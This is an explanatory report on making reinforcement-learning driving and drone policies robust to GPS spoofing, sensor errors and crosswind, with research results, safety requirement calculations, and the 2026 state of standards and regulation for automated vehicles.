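Some false readings will get past a vehicle's detectors and sensor fusion, so researchers also try to make the software that chooses the vehicle's actions tolerate them. Much of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, usually in simulation, and receives a numerical reward for good results such as making progress without a crash. The program learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions that bring the most reward over time.

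*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the policy in most recent driving research is a neural network. Training adjusts the network only for the inputs it receives, so if those are all clean, nothing ensures that the network will behave sensibly when a speed or distance is slightly wrong.

Some driving decisions also have a threshold. Suppose a policy turns left across traffic when the oncoming car is more than 40 metres away, and brakes hard otherwise. If the car is 39.5 metres away, an error of one metre can make the policy accelerate instead of braking. The wrong action then puts the vehicle in a situation that was rare in training, where the policy's next action is also less reliable.

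### Random variation during training

The simplest remedy is domain randomization, which varies the simulator at random so that the policy has to cope with the variation:

1. Before each simulated drive, the simulator draws the vehicle's mass, tyre grip and steering delay from set ranges.
2. During the drive, it adds random errors to the sensor readings and random pushes to the vehicle.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase its average reward over all these drives.

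Training can include process disturbances, such as random pushes and changes in grip, and measurement disturbances, such as random sensor errors. Training on these random disturbances improves a policy's average result rather than its worst one, so it suits wind and ordinary sensor noise better than attacks.

The ranges used in training are often modest. For racing drones, *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied thrust, drag and inertia by 10% in either direction and mass by 5%, and delayed the controls by up to 40 milliseconds. The policy then flew real drones without further training.

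A test on a small car suggests that simulation alone is a poor way to judge which variations matter in training. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive*, trained a policy to slide a one-tenth-scale car around curves. They varied the path, the starting state and the tyres, and added random disturbances to the motion. Leaving out the disturbances slightly improved the results in simulation, but only the policy trained with all four kinds of variation transferred successfully to the physical car. The experiment supports using this method to handle disturbed motion, but it didn't test bad sensor data, because a motion-capture system gave the car its position.

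Random variation can't replace an accurate simulator. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a survey, describes a four-legged robot for which varying the dynamics was not enough. The engineers first had to improve their model of the motors, and then varied only what remained uncertain. There is also little theory to help choose the ranges of variation. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), the known limits on how much performance a policy can lose between simulation and reality all require a finite set of actions, so they don't cover steering, which is continuous.

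*MAVP* (2026) applied the same idea to a mobile robot, training it with random errors in its position and heading while keeping the correct action as the target. This improved the robot's success rate at every tested noise level, up to 4 centimetres and 2 degrees. But the test errors were independent at each step, unlike the constant offset that a spoofer can produce.

Two studies measured how such training affects accuracy when the inputs are correct, though they tested networks that predict a map of the nearby lanes rather than policies that steer. In *D2HDMap* (2026), small GPS drifts sharply reduced accuracy unless the network had trained with position errors, and that training did not reduce accuracy on clean inputs. *NavMapFusion* (2025) found a small loss. When the network received a navigation map of the wrong place, its accuracy score fell from 26.6% to 20.1%. After training in which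 10% of the maps were wrong, it scored 24.4% with a wrong map and 25.9% with the right one. It gained 4.3 points with a wrong map and lost 0.7 with the right one, so its average score improves only if more than about 14% of maps are wrong. A developer might still accept the loss, since a badly wrong lane map can do far more harm than a slightly less accurate one.

### Training against an opponent that disturbs the vehicle

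Random pushes rarely include the most harmful sequence. Adversarial reinforcement learning therefore trains a second network, the opponent, to find it. Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to a simulated car that had to keep or change lanes on an empty three-lane road. The opponent could alter the car's steering and acceleration by up to 20% of their maximum. Training alternated between two steps:

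1. Hold the opponent fixed and update the driving policy five times to increase its reward.
2. Hold the driving policy fixed and update the opponent five times to reduce that reward.

The opponent acts like a gust of wind, because it changes the car's true motion and the policy observes the result correctly. Training against it is a learned counterpart of H-infinity control, which is also designed for the worst disturbance of a given size.

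The basic version trained poorly. The opponent almost always did best by using its full strength, so the policy adapted to that one pattern and handled other patterns badly. Some policies became too cautious, and others failed so often early in training that they never recovered.

Ma and colleagues gave the opponent extra reward for staying below its maximum strength, which encouraged it to start with weak disturbances and strengthen them as the driver improved. They also trained each side against the average of the other's past behaviour instead of its latest version. With both changes, the car never left the road, even when a new opponent trained specifically against the finished policy. The performance of an ordinarily trained policy dropped quickly in the same test.

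Each test consisted of 500 drives lasting at most ten seconds. Zero failures in 500 drives is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 0.6% per drive, or about two failures an hour under constant attack.

Most of the other robust policies were less safe and less efficient than the ordinarily trained policy when the researchers altered the simulated car, for example by limiting how fast it could steer. Only the version with both changes was safer, though it was slightly less efficient. The researchers based the steering limit on a real test vehicle but did not use the policy to drive that vehicle.

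The opponent was also stronger than real wind. Its 20% limit allowed a steering change of 4 degrees, more than 40 times the change needed to balance the strong crosswind in the earlier example. It could reverse direction every twentieth of a second, whereas the gusts that move a car most last a second or longer. A policy trained against such an opponent may drive too cautiously in ordinary wind. A more realistic opponent would apply a limited side force and yaw moment that change no faster than measured gusts.

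### Training against worst-case observations

A false position needs a different model, because the vehicle's true motion is unaffected until the policy reacts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, supplied one, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. They illustrate it with a car that crashes into a wall because of a GPS error. Each step works as follows:

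1. The vehicle is in a true state s.
2. An adversary picks a false state ŝ from a set B(s), which contains every observation it may substitute for s.
3. The policy π chooses an action a using ŝ.
4. The vehicle moves to its next state according to s and a. The false state affects this movement only through the action.

B(s) might contain every position within one metre of the true one. The adversary represents a spoofer who can produce any position error of up to one metre.

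Zhang and colleagues proved a limit on the damage. Let V(s) be the total reward the policy expects with correct observations, and Ṽ(s) the total under the worst adversary. Then

max [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α · max D(π(s), π(ŝ))

The maximum on the left is over all states, and the maximum on the right is over all states and all ŝ in B(s). D measures how much the policy's action probabilities differ between the true and false states, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). A false observation can't do much harm if it barely changes the policy's actions.

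The constant α is very large, however:

α = 2 · [1 + γ / (1 − γ)²] · R

R is the largest reward in a single step, ignoring its sign, and the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. With the common choice of γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800R. But the total discounted reward always lies between −100R and 100R, so no attack can reduce it by more than 200R. The formula therefore gives a tighter limit only when D is below about 1%. It gives a reason to train policies whose actions change little when inputs are perturbed, but it is rarely a useful safety guarantee.

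The training method adds a smoothness penalty to the usual objective. For a single action such as steering, where the policy draws from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the penalty is

½ · Σ max [μ(ŝ) − μ(s)]² / σ²

The sum is over the states in the training data, and the maximum is over the false states in B(s). For each state, the algorithm looks for the permitted error that changes the action most, then adjusts the network to reduce that change. It can search for the error directly, which may miss the worst one, or calculate an upper bound on the change.

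Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty on simulated walking robots. The table gives the average reward, rounded to whole numbers, for the version that searches directly. The last column shows the reward under the most damaging of five kinds of disturbance.

| Robot and training | Correct inputs | Random noise | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, ordinary | 3,168 | 2,915 | 733 |
| Hopper, with penalty | 3,523 | 3,080 | 1,403 |
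| Walker, ordinary | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 |
| Walker, with penalty | 4,912 | 4,895 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid, ordinary | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |
| Humanoid, with penalty | 6,624 | 6,614 | 6,074 |

Random noise hardly affected the ordinary policies, so a developer who tested only with noise would have missed their vulnerability to attack. The penalty did not reduce the reward on correct inputs for any of these robots, and it raised the Humanoid's considerably. But the Hopper still lost more than half its reward under attack.

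Simply attacking the policy during training worked much worse, because a policy that can't yet walk learns little from false information about its body. When the researchers attacked half of the training steps, the Hopper's reward on correct inputs fell from 3,168 to 174.

### How smoothness can weaken wind resistance

A lane-keeping policy could lose more from a smoothness penalty than the walking robots did, since they faced no wind. In the earlier lane-keeping example, with PC at 20, the one-metre gust moved the car 5 centimetres and the one-metre position error moved it 95. A false position changes the steering in proportion to C, so the penalty pushes training toward a smaller C. If training reduced PC to 1, the gust and the false position would each move the car 50 centimetres, which would make the car less sensitive to spoofing but ten times as sensitive to wind.

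This conflict arises because the controller has only one measurement. A policy that also receives lane lines from a camera can respond strongly to them and weakly to the satellite position. For this training, B(s) should change only the inputs that the attack can reach, because making the policy less sensitive to every input would also make it respond less to real changes.

### Certificates for single actions

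The method that calculates an upper limit can also certify an action, meaning it can prove that no error in B(s) changes the action by more than a stated amount, or changes it at all when the policy chooses among a few discrete actions. Zhang and colleagues measured the share of certified actions in four Atari games, where B(s) allowed each pixel to change by at most 1/255 of its range. One version of their policy kept a perfect score of 21 in Pong under attack even though none of its actions could be certified, so an uncertified action may still be safe in practice.

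A certificate also doesn't cover errors outside the set. A change of 1/255 is a single brightness step, far less than fog or glare causes. Proofs generally become harder as the set grows, because a larger set is more likely to contain a situation where the correct action is different. If the policy's normal action is wrong, the certificate only guarantees that a small error won't change it.

### A left turn under attack

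In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (October 2025), Fan, Wei and colleagues applied adversarial training to a simulated left turn across oncoming traffic. Their policy, IGCARL, controls only acceleration. Its inputs are the car's own speed and heading and the distance, direction and speed of the six nearest vehicles.

Many earlier opponents tried to reduce the driver's total reward, which they could do by making the ride slow or uncomfortable. Fan and colleagues rewarded their opponent only for collisions and let it plan over many steps, so that small errors could add up to a crash. They also constrained the driving policy to avoid actions with a high risk of collision when its inputs were correct, and to keep its action on false inputs close to its action on correct ones. The second constraint is a form of smoothness penalty.

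The table shows how often the car completed the turn without a collision over 200 simulated turns. ε is the largest change the attacker could make to any input. SAC is a standard learning method, and DARRL was the strongest earlier robust method.

| Attack size | SAC | DARRL | IGCARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| ε = 0.01 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 96.0% |
| ε = 0.03 | 35.4% | 57.3% | 74.5% |
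| ε = 0.05 | 6.5% | 68.2% | 87.2% |

The paper's headline improvement of at least 27.9% is relative. At the largest attack size, the success rate rose by 19 percentage points, from 68.2% to 87.2%, and the remaining 12.8% of turns ended in a collision. Under the smallest attack, IGCARL did slightly worse than ordinary SAC. With no attack, it drove about 4% more slowly than SAC.

Both robust methods did better at ε = 0.05 than at 0.03, which is odd because an attacker with the larger limit can also make any change allowed under the smaller one. Either the policies in the two rows differed, or the stronger attack failed to find the most harmful errors. If the attack failed, the true worst-case success rate at 0.05 would be no higher than 74.5%.

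IGCARL's robustness to attacks carried over to random noise better than DARRL's did. With noise of size 0.05, IGCARL's action never changed by more than 0.15, while DARRL's sometimes changed by more than 0.2. Fan and colleagues measured only the change in action in this test, so we don't know whether the noise would have made either policy crash more often.

Smoothness alone did not protect a policy from attack. TD3, another standard method, was the steadiest of the other policies under small single-step changes, but it completed only about 5% of turns under the largest planned attack. A policy that reacts mildly to each error can still drift into a collision over many steps, and it can also choose the wrong action consistently.

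### Small aircraft with corrupted GPS

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, March 2026) concerns small delivery aircraft, not cars. Each simulated aircraft follows a fixed route and can only speed up, slow down or hold its speed. It relies on its own GPS position and those that nearby aircraft broadcast. At each step, with probability R, an adversary shifts the observed positions by up to 60 metres along each axis. Opposite errors for two aircraft can total 120 metres along an axis, more than the 100-metre distance that counts as a near collision.

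Searching for the worst error at every step is slow, so Zongo and colleagues use a formula:

false state = true state − κ · sign(∇V)

κ is the largest permitted error in each input, and ∇V gives the direction in which each input raises the expected reward. The formula moves every input as far as allowed in the opposite direction.

When positions were correct, the robust policy was about as safe as the ordinary one. The ordinary policy had almost no near collisions until about 25% of observations were corrupted, while the robust policy had almost none until about 35%. At 95%, the highest rate for which the paper gives counts, the robust policy had roughly 5 near collisions per simulated episode, compared with 18 for the ordinary policy.

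The researchers first trained a policy on correct positions. They then trained a robust policy, penalising it for departing from the original policy and for acting differently on false inputs. Without the first penalty, near collisions were frequent even with correct positions.

The formula selects the false picture with the lowest expected reward, which tends to make the traffic look dangerous, but a real spoofer would gain more by making dangerous traffic look safe. The training may therefore prepare the aircraft better for false alarms than for hidden threats. Zhang and colleagues had warned in 2020 that minimising V in this way does not measure the harm from acting on a false observation.

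The adversary also decides independently at each step whether to corrupt the observation. Zongo and colleagues say that a real spoofer can instead shift the position slowly and consistently, and they expect their policy's advantage to shrink against such an attack. Slow, consistent shifts are the most threatening pattern for a car's sensor fusion. They compared their policy only with an ordinary one, so we can't tell whether their method is better than training with random noise.

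### Attacks outside the training set

Robust training can reduce performance when the attack differs from the one used in training. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025) tested simulated drones against a fixed kind of satellite spoofing that was absent from training. The best existing robust method completed only 20–24% of missions, fewer than an ordinary policy did.

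Panda and colleagues instead began with weak artificial attacks and strengthened them in stages. At each stage, they kept the errors in the policy's reward predictions similar to those in the previous stage so that the policy would not forget what it had learned. This policy completed 99–100% of missions.

They also proved that the loss of performance is limited if a new attack produces prediction errors similar to those in the final training stage. A developer can check this condition for simulated attacks but not for unforeseen ones. Like the left-turn and delivery-aircraft studies, this one reports only simulation results, so none of them shows how worst-case training performs with a real receiver or a real vehicle's delays.

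### End-to-end driving models

End-to-end models are harder to protect in this way because their inputs include whole camera images, and a realistic set B(s) for fog or glare is hard to write down. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the model during the drive instead of preparing it for every disturbance in advance. For each new image, the method makes small changes to the network that increase its confidence in its detections and bring its previous plan closer to how the car actually moved. It keeps a change only if the previous plan then fits the motion better. On average, it alters 0.11% of the network's parameters and takes 20 milliseconds.

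The researchers tested six models on recorded drives with random GPS errors of one metre, heading errors of 2 degrees and blurred images, all at once. The table gives the collision rates of the planned paths for five of the models.

| Model | Clean inputs | Disturbed inputs | Disturbed, with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29% | 1.30% | 0.32% |
| ST-P3 | 1.61% | 3.08% | 2.35% |
| DistillDrive | 0.07% | 0.77% | 0.70% |
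| DiffusionDrive | 0.08% | 0.26% | 0.25% |
| CoIRL-AD | 0.18% | 0.19% | 0.19% |

UniAD recovered almost completely, but DistillDrive's collision rate remained ten times its value on clean inputs, so the method's benefit on one model is a poor guide to its benefit on another. A better match with past motion also does not guarantee fewer collisions. In a separate test with image noise, a version of the method that used only the motion signal brought UniAD's paths closer to the recorded ones but raised its collision rate from 0.95% to 0.99%.

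In a recording, the car follows its original path whatever the model plans, so errors can't build up as they would on the road. The tests also used random disturbances. They did not include a spoofer falsifying the car's measured motion, which might corrupt the signal the method uses to correct itself.

A separate safety controller is another option, and it can also make a car too cautious. Sahu and colleagues tested two end-to-end systems, Interfuser, which has such a controller, and Transfuser, which does not. When an attack blurred every eleventh camera image, Interfuser's driving score was 70 out of 100 and Transfuser's was 36. Without any attack, Transfuser scored 100, but Interfuser scored only 74 because it drove slowly, made unnecessary stops and ran out of time. The test used only one route and its scores vary a lot. Interfuser scored 100 under some of the other attacks, better than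 with clean images, so the difference between the two systems is only weak evidence that the controller helped.

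## What robustness safety-critical deployment requires

Studies of robust training mostly compare one policy with another. A company that wants to put driverless trucks on public roads needs a fixed requirement to meet, because the better of two policies may still be unsafe. "Robust to wind" is too vague to test. A testable requirement states five things:

1. the disturbance and its range
2. how far the vehicle may deviate
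3. how often it may exceed that deviation
4. how quickly it must detect the problem
5. what it must do next (the fallback)

### How far the vehicle may deviate

The permitted deviation depends on the widths of the lane and the vehicle. Reid, Houts and colleagues at Ford calculated it for US roads in *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). A freeway lane is 3.6 metres wide and the largest passenger vehicles are 2.1 metres wide, which leaves 0.75 metres on each side. On a curve, a straight vehicle takes up slightly more of the lane, so this space shrinks to 0.72 metres.

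An error in heading uses up some of that space, because it swings the ends of the vehicle sideways. Their rule of thumb is

position error + vehicle length × heading error ≤ space on each side

with the heading error in radians. For a vehicle 5.8 metres long, a heading error of 1.5 degrees uses 0.15 metres and leaves 0.57 metres for the error in sideways position.

| Vehicle and road | Space on each side | Limit on position error |
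|---|---|---|
| Mid-size car, freeway | 0.85 m | 0.72 m |
| Largest passenger vehicle, freeway | 0.72 m | 0.57 m |
| Six-wheel pickup, freeway | 0.56 m | 0.40 m |
| Mid-size car, local road | 0.48 m | 0.44 m |
| Largest passenger vehicle, local road | 0.33 m | 0.29 m |

The table leaves out large trucks, which have less room. A semitrailer can be 2.6 metres wide, which leaves only 0.5 metres on each side in a straight freeway lane. If we treat the truck as a rigid body 20 metres long, a heading error of half a degree moves each end sideways by another 9 centimetres.

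These limits cover only the error in the vehicle's estimate of its position, and leave no room for map errors or for a gust that pushes the vehicle off its planned path. *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) divides the freeway budget equally between localization and the map, allowing each 0.41 metres of error for lane keeping. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so two errors of 0.41 metres make about 0.58 metres, which uses the whole budget and leaves no allowance for wind.

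### How often it may fail

Reid and colleagues also derived a permitted failure rate. They started from the goal of making roads about a hundred times safer, which would match the record of US commercial aviation:

1. The goal allows 2 fatal crashes per 10 billion miles.
2. If one failure in 100 causes a fatal crash, it allows 2 failures per 100 million miles.
3. Half of these go to the vehicle's mechanical and electrical systems and half to the driving system, which gives each 1 per 100 million miles.
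4. Localization gets a tenth of the driving system's share, or 1 per billion miles.
5. At speeds of 10 to 85 miles an hour, this is between 1 and 8.5 failures per 100 million hours. They adopt the stricter end, 1 per 100 million hours.

The vehicle continuously calculates an upper bound on its own position error. If the bound exceeds the permitted limit, the vehicle can react, for example by stopping. A failure here means that the true error exceeds that limit while the calculated bound is still below it, so there is no warning. A false GPS position with a low stated uncertainty can cause such a failure.

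The second step is the weakest, because the ratio comes from police-reported crashes of human drivers, and a truck that leaves its lane at 65 miles an hour may kill someone more than once in 100 times. The calculation also does not account for attacks, whose frequency nobody knows.

If errors followed a bell curve, a system whose error was below 0.20 metres 95% of the time would stay within the 0.57-metre limit as often as required. Baidu's localization system is more accurate than that in normal driving, but the errors an attacker causes don't follow a bell curve.

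Road testing can't demonstrate a rate as low as one failure in 100 million hours. Showing it with 95% confidence would take 300 million hours of driving without a failure, or about 34 years for 1,000 vehicles driving day and night. Developers therefore split the problem into parts they can test separately. If a vehicle has two independent checks on its position, and each fails in one hour out of 10,000, both fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Testing each check for 30,000 hours without a failure would be enough to support its figure. But if just 1% of one check's failures also disable the other, both fail about once in a million hours, which is a hundred times too often. A storm that affects several sensors at once can easily cause such shared failures.

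### Two example requirements

The table gives one requirement for false GPS and one for crosswind, for a truck 2.6 metres wide on a straight freeway. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any regulator. The wind limits in the first row are those Aurora published for its 2025 launch.

| | False GPS | Crosswind |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance and range | An attacker makes the receiver report any position within 10 m of the true one, with normal stated uncertainty, at any moment and in any weather the ODD allows | Sustained wind up to 25 mph and gusts up to 35 mph from any direction, trailer empty or full, road dry or wet |
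| Permitted deviation | No part of the truck or trailer crosses a lane line (0.5 m) | The same |
| Permitted failure rate | Fewer than 1 in 100 attacks by a skilled team that knows the design | Fewer than 1 crossing in 10 million miles of strong wind |
| Time to detect | Before the position estimate is wrong by 0.3 m | Within 10 seconds of the wind exceeding the limit |
| Fallback | Discard the satellite data and the corrupted estimate, then drive to a safe stopping place by lidar and lane lines. Stop in the lane only if neither is usable | Slow down, leave at the next exit and park. Until then, stay in the lane in gusts up to 45 mph |

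The detection limit for false GPS is in metres rather than seconds because attacks differ in speed. The most aggressive attack in the LD3 study averaged 0.2 metres per second. At that speed, the position estimate would be wrong by 0.3 metres after 1.5 seconds, and the truck would have one more second to correct its course. LD3 would fail this requirement because its 0.6-metre allowance is too large for a truck.

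The failure rate for wind is an average over all miles driven, while the rate for false GPS is the share of attacks that succeed. If a truck drives 1% of its miles in strong wind, one crossing per 10 million windy miles is one per billion miles overall. If a team makes 300 independent attempts to attack with false GPS and none succeeds, it has shown with 95% confidence that attacks of that kind succeed less than 1% of the time.

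### Which standard covers which hazard

Several documents divide the work of showing that a vehicle is safe. Each treats a different cause of harm.

| Document | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | A lidar loses power |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards in a system that has no fault | Spray hides a car from a working lidar |
| ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155 | Attacks | Someone sends a false position |
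| ISO/PAS 8800 | Components that use AI | A network has trained on too few images of rain |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for the whole vehicle | The developer argues that the remaining risk is acceptable |

All of these are voluntary standards unless a law or contract requires them, except Regulation 155, which is binding in the countries that apply it. Carmakers there need an approved system for managing cyber risks before they can sell a vehicle type.

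Teams that follow these documents separately can miss the combination of spoofing and rain. The ISO 21448 team tests the truck in rain with genuine satellite signals, the security team sends false positions on a dry day, and the truck passes both tests. The ISO 26262 team finds no fault, because the receiver and the lidar both work as designed. But nobody has tested a false position in the rain, when the filter gives the lidar less weight.

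The annex to Regulation 155 gives satellite navigation messages as an example of what an attacker might spoof, and it lists verification by the vehicle that messages are authentic as the remedy. Ordinary civilian GPS signals carry no signature to verify, so a carmaker has to rely on other checks.

A good place to address the gap is the safety case, which Aurora describes as a logical argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. The developer breaks the main claim into smaller claims until test results can support each one. One of these could be that the truck stays in its lane when given a false position in the heaviest rain its ODD allows. Aurora considers the ODD when it identifies security threats, which should make such combinations of attack and weather easier to find.

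A safety case depends on the judgment of the people who review it. At Aurora, a board of senior leaders reviews any requirement that fails its test and can accept the remaining risk. The board knows the system well, but its members work for the company that wants to launch it.

### The law in late 2026

The UN vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving in June 2026. UN Regulation 185 is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 also serves countries such as the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), Regulation 185 will take effect unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of 30 July 2026.

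Both rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the draft compares the system with a competent and careful human driver. This benchmark is demanding for false GPS, because a careful driver whose navigation app shows the wrong street still stays in the lane. A truck that steers off the road because of a false position falls below it.

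The UN rules set out when a vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition but not how, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from the engineering body that defined the levels of driving automation, interprets them as requiring the vehicle to aim for a safe and lawful place after it leaves its ODD. But under another SAE proposal, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the manufacturer must report a failure to reach the condition but not a stop in an unsafe place. If that reading is right, a truck that stops in a live lane just beyond a bend may count as a success. Governments and industry began working through such questions at a workshop in October 2026.

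The EU already has detailed rules for driverless vehicles, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). They contain these demands:

- **Sensor failure:** The ADS must diagnose its own faults. It may continue after a minor one but must stop if it can no longer perform the whole driving task.
- **Weather:** It must recognise rain, snow, fog and light levels, anticipate when it will leave its ODD, and stop when it reaches the boundary. The manufacturer decides where the boundary lies.
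- **Interference:** It must have protection from "unauthorised access" under UN Regulation 155.
- **Stopping:** It must come to a standstill in the safest possible place, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It may leave only after a check confirms that the cause has gone.

The list of ODD conditions doesn't mention wind or satellite interference, although it is not exhaustive. "Unauthorised access" also describes spoofing poorly, because the attacker never enters the vehicle's computers. The vehicle must record its position as GPS coordinates for each emergency or stop. After a spoofing attack, that record could contain the false position, so investigators would need the lidar data or other evidence to establish where the vehicle was.

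The EU has limited these vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type each year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares to lift that limit, starting with vehicles that park themselves. Such a vehicle may continue if it appears to have left its permitted area only because of a brief localization error. This is sensible at parking speeds, but a false position can also make a vehicle outside its permitted area appear to be inside it.

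The US appears to have no federal standard for how well an ADS must cope with weather or interference. NHTSA's *ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2024) proposed a voluntary national programme. The agency has since proposed changes to existing standards, such as *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026), which concerns gear selection. The UN technical regulation does not bind American companies directly, but according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each participating country is expected to start incorporating the rules into its own law or give written notice of why it can't. For now, the agency's strongest power is to act after something goes wrong, as it did with Waymo's flood recall.

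States fill part of the gap. California's 2018 deployment rules require a company to name the conditions its vehicles can't handle, such as snow, fog, black ice and wet roads. The company must also certify that its vehicles won't drive themselves outside their operational design domain. A 2025 Texas law requires authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles, which must be able to reach a minimal risk condition if the automated driving system fails.

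The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that hold automated vehicles to at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so most of the detailed requirements are still to come.

None of these laws appears to set a number for wind speed, position error or resistance to spoofing, so the manufacturer has to choose the numbers and defend them. This lets the rules cover many kinds of vehicles, but two companies can meet the same law with very different margins. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation, calls the UN rules a beginning rather than a "definitive validation of this technology".

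### The limits that truck operators publish

Aurora is unusual in publishing a numerical wind limit. At its 2025 launch, its trucks could drive without a human in sustained winds of up to 25 miles an hour and gusts of up to 35. The company planned to extend driverless operation to bad weather later that year, so its current limits may differ. When conditions reduce visibility or safety too much, the truck slows down or pulls over, and a remote specialist reviews the situation. If possible, the truck stops at a preselected place on a road beside the highway rather than on the shoulder. Aurora does not send trucks out when roads are icy.

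A crosswind of 35 miles an hour pushes about 50% harder than one of 25 on a vehicle travelling at 65, based on side-force coefficients measured on the Loughborough car model. This is only a rough guide for trucks, which have a different shape.

Kodiak also develops driverless trucks, and its *First Responder Interaction Plan* lists "moderate rain, light fog, moderate winds, etc." as acceptable. Outside its ODD, a Kodiak truck pulls over and waits for instructions from the company's command centre. The plan also asks police and firefighters to call if a truck seems to be driving outside its ODD. Kodiak may well use exact limits internally, but an officer beside a windy highway can't tell whether the wind is still "moderate".

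Even an exact wind limit must specify where and how wind speed is measured. A weather station in a sheltered valley may report 20 miles an hour while a truck on a nearby bridge meets gusts of 40. A sensor on the truck's roof would better reflect the wind the truck meets, but the truck disturbs the air around it, so engineers would have to correct the readings.

### Restricting operation or building in more tolerance

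A developer can either keep vehicles away from a disturbance or make them able to withstand it. Keeping them away is quicker and usually easier to prove safe. If winds exceed the limit 2% of the time, a truck that stays parked during them loses about 2% of its working hours, plus any trips canceled because of a wrong forecast. To recover those hours, the developer would have to collect evidence about rare and dangerous gusts, which is probably not worth the effort at first for most routes.

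Restriction works only for hazards that someone has thought of and can recognise in time. Following ISO 21448, Aurora sorts driving situations by whether its engineers know about them and whether the truck handles them safely. Ice is known and unsafe, so the company avoids it. Its example of a hazard that developers might never have considered is a truck carrying a wind turbine blade. Flooding is a known hazard, but Waymo's cars in Atlanta were flooded before the warning came.

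A restricted truck must also be able to handle some wind beyond its limit, because it can't leave the road at once. If it slows to 45 miles an hour, it needs almost seven minutes to reach an exit five miles ahead. The wind may keep rising during that time, so the example requirement includes lane keeping in gusts of up to 45 miles an hour, even though the operating limit is 35. Without that margin, the truck would be hardest to control when it needed to pull over.

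A developer can restrict operation in regions with known satellite interference, or allow driving there only where the vehicle can reliably match lidar data to its map. It can't do the same for a targeted attack, because nobody can forecast one. It is better to restrict operation for hazards that are rare and easy to forecast, and to design vehicles to tolerate those that come suddenly or that someone can cause on purpose.

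### How tests supply the evidence

No single test can show that a truck meets either example requirement. Besides simulation and track driving, developers can use fault injection, in which an engineer replaces a sensor's output with a wrong value, or disables a part, and records how the vehicle reacts. Developers can also expose a real receiver to live jamming or spoofing signals at an authorised site, as at Jammertest in Norway.

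| Method | Evidence about false GPS | Evidence about crosswind | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Many attack timings in many kinds of weather | Rare gusts with different loads | Errors in the models of sensors, tyres and wind |
| Fault injection | Detection time and steering after a known false position | Control with slow steering or a failed sensor | Bypasses the receiver's response to radio signals |
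| Track test | Whether the fallback stops the truck safely | The response of a real truck and trailer | Few runs in few conditions |
| Live interference test | Whether the receiver accepts false signals, and the uncertainty it reports | None | Few permitted places and dates |

Aurora simulated fatal crashes involving large trucks on its route between Dallas and Houston from 2018 to 2022. Its system avoided the collision in all 29 cases where it could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash. This is good evidence that the system avoids many fatal human mistakes. But human drivers don't use satellite positioning to steer, so none of these crashes involved a truck following a false position off the road.

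The methods are most useful in sequence. For false GPS, a live test can record the positions and uncertainties that a real receiver reports under attack. Engineers can then feed those readings to a truck moving on a track, and finally use simulation to vary the timing, road and rain. The 300 attempts in the example requirement should come from many different drives, so that they are independent.

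Engineers can measure a wind gust on the track and reproduce it in simulation. If the simulated truck moves 20 centimetres and the real one moves 35, the model needs correcting before anyone uses it to predict how the truck will respond to gusts too rare or dangerous to test. The EU requires manufacturers to summarise how they checked the credibility of their simulation tools, and UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) also covers simulation credibility. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN technical regulation requires evidence from simulation, tracks and real roads.

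Testing continues after launch. Aurora tracks measures such as the rate of hard braking, since an increase may reveal a problem before it causes a crash. An operator could also record how often satellite and lidar positions disagree, and in what weather. Those records would show how often its trucks encounter interference, and whether rain makes the position estimate follow the satellites more closely.
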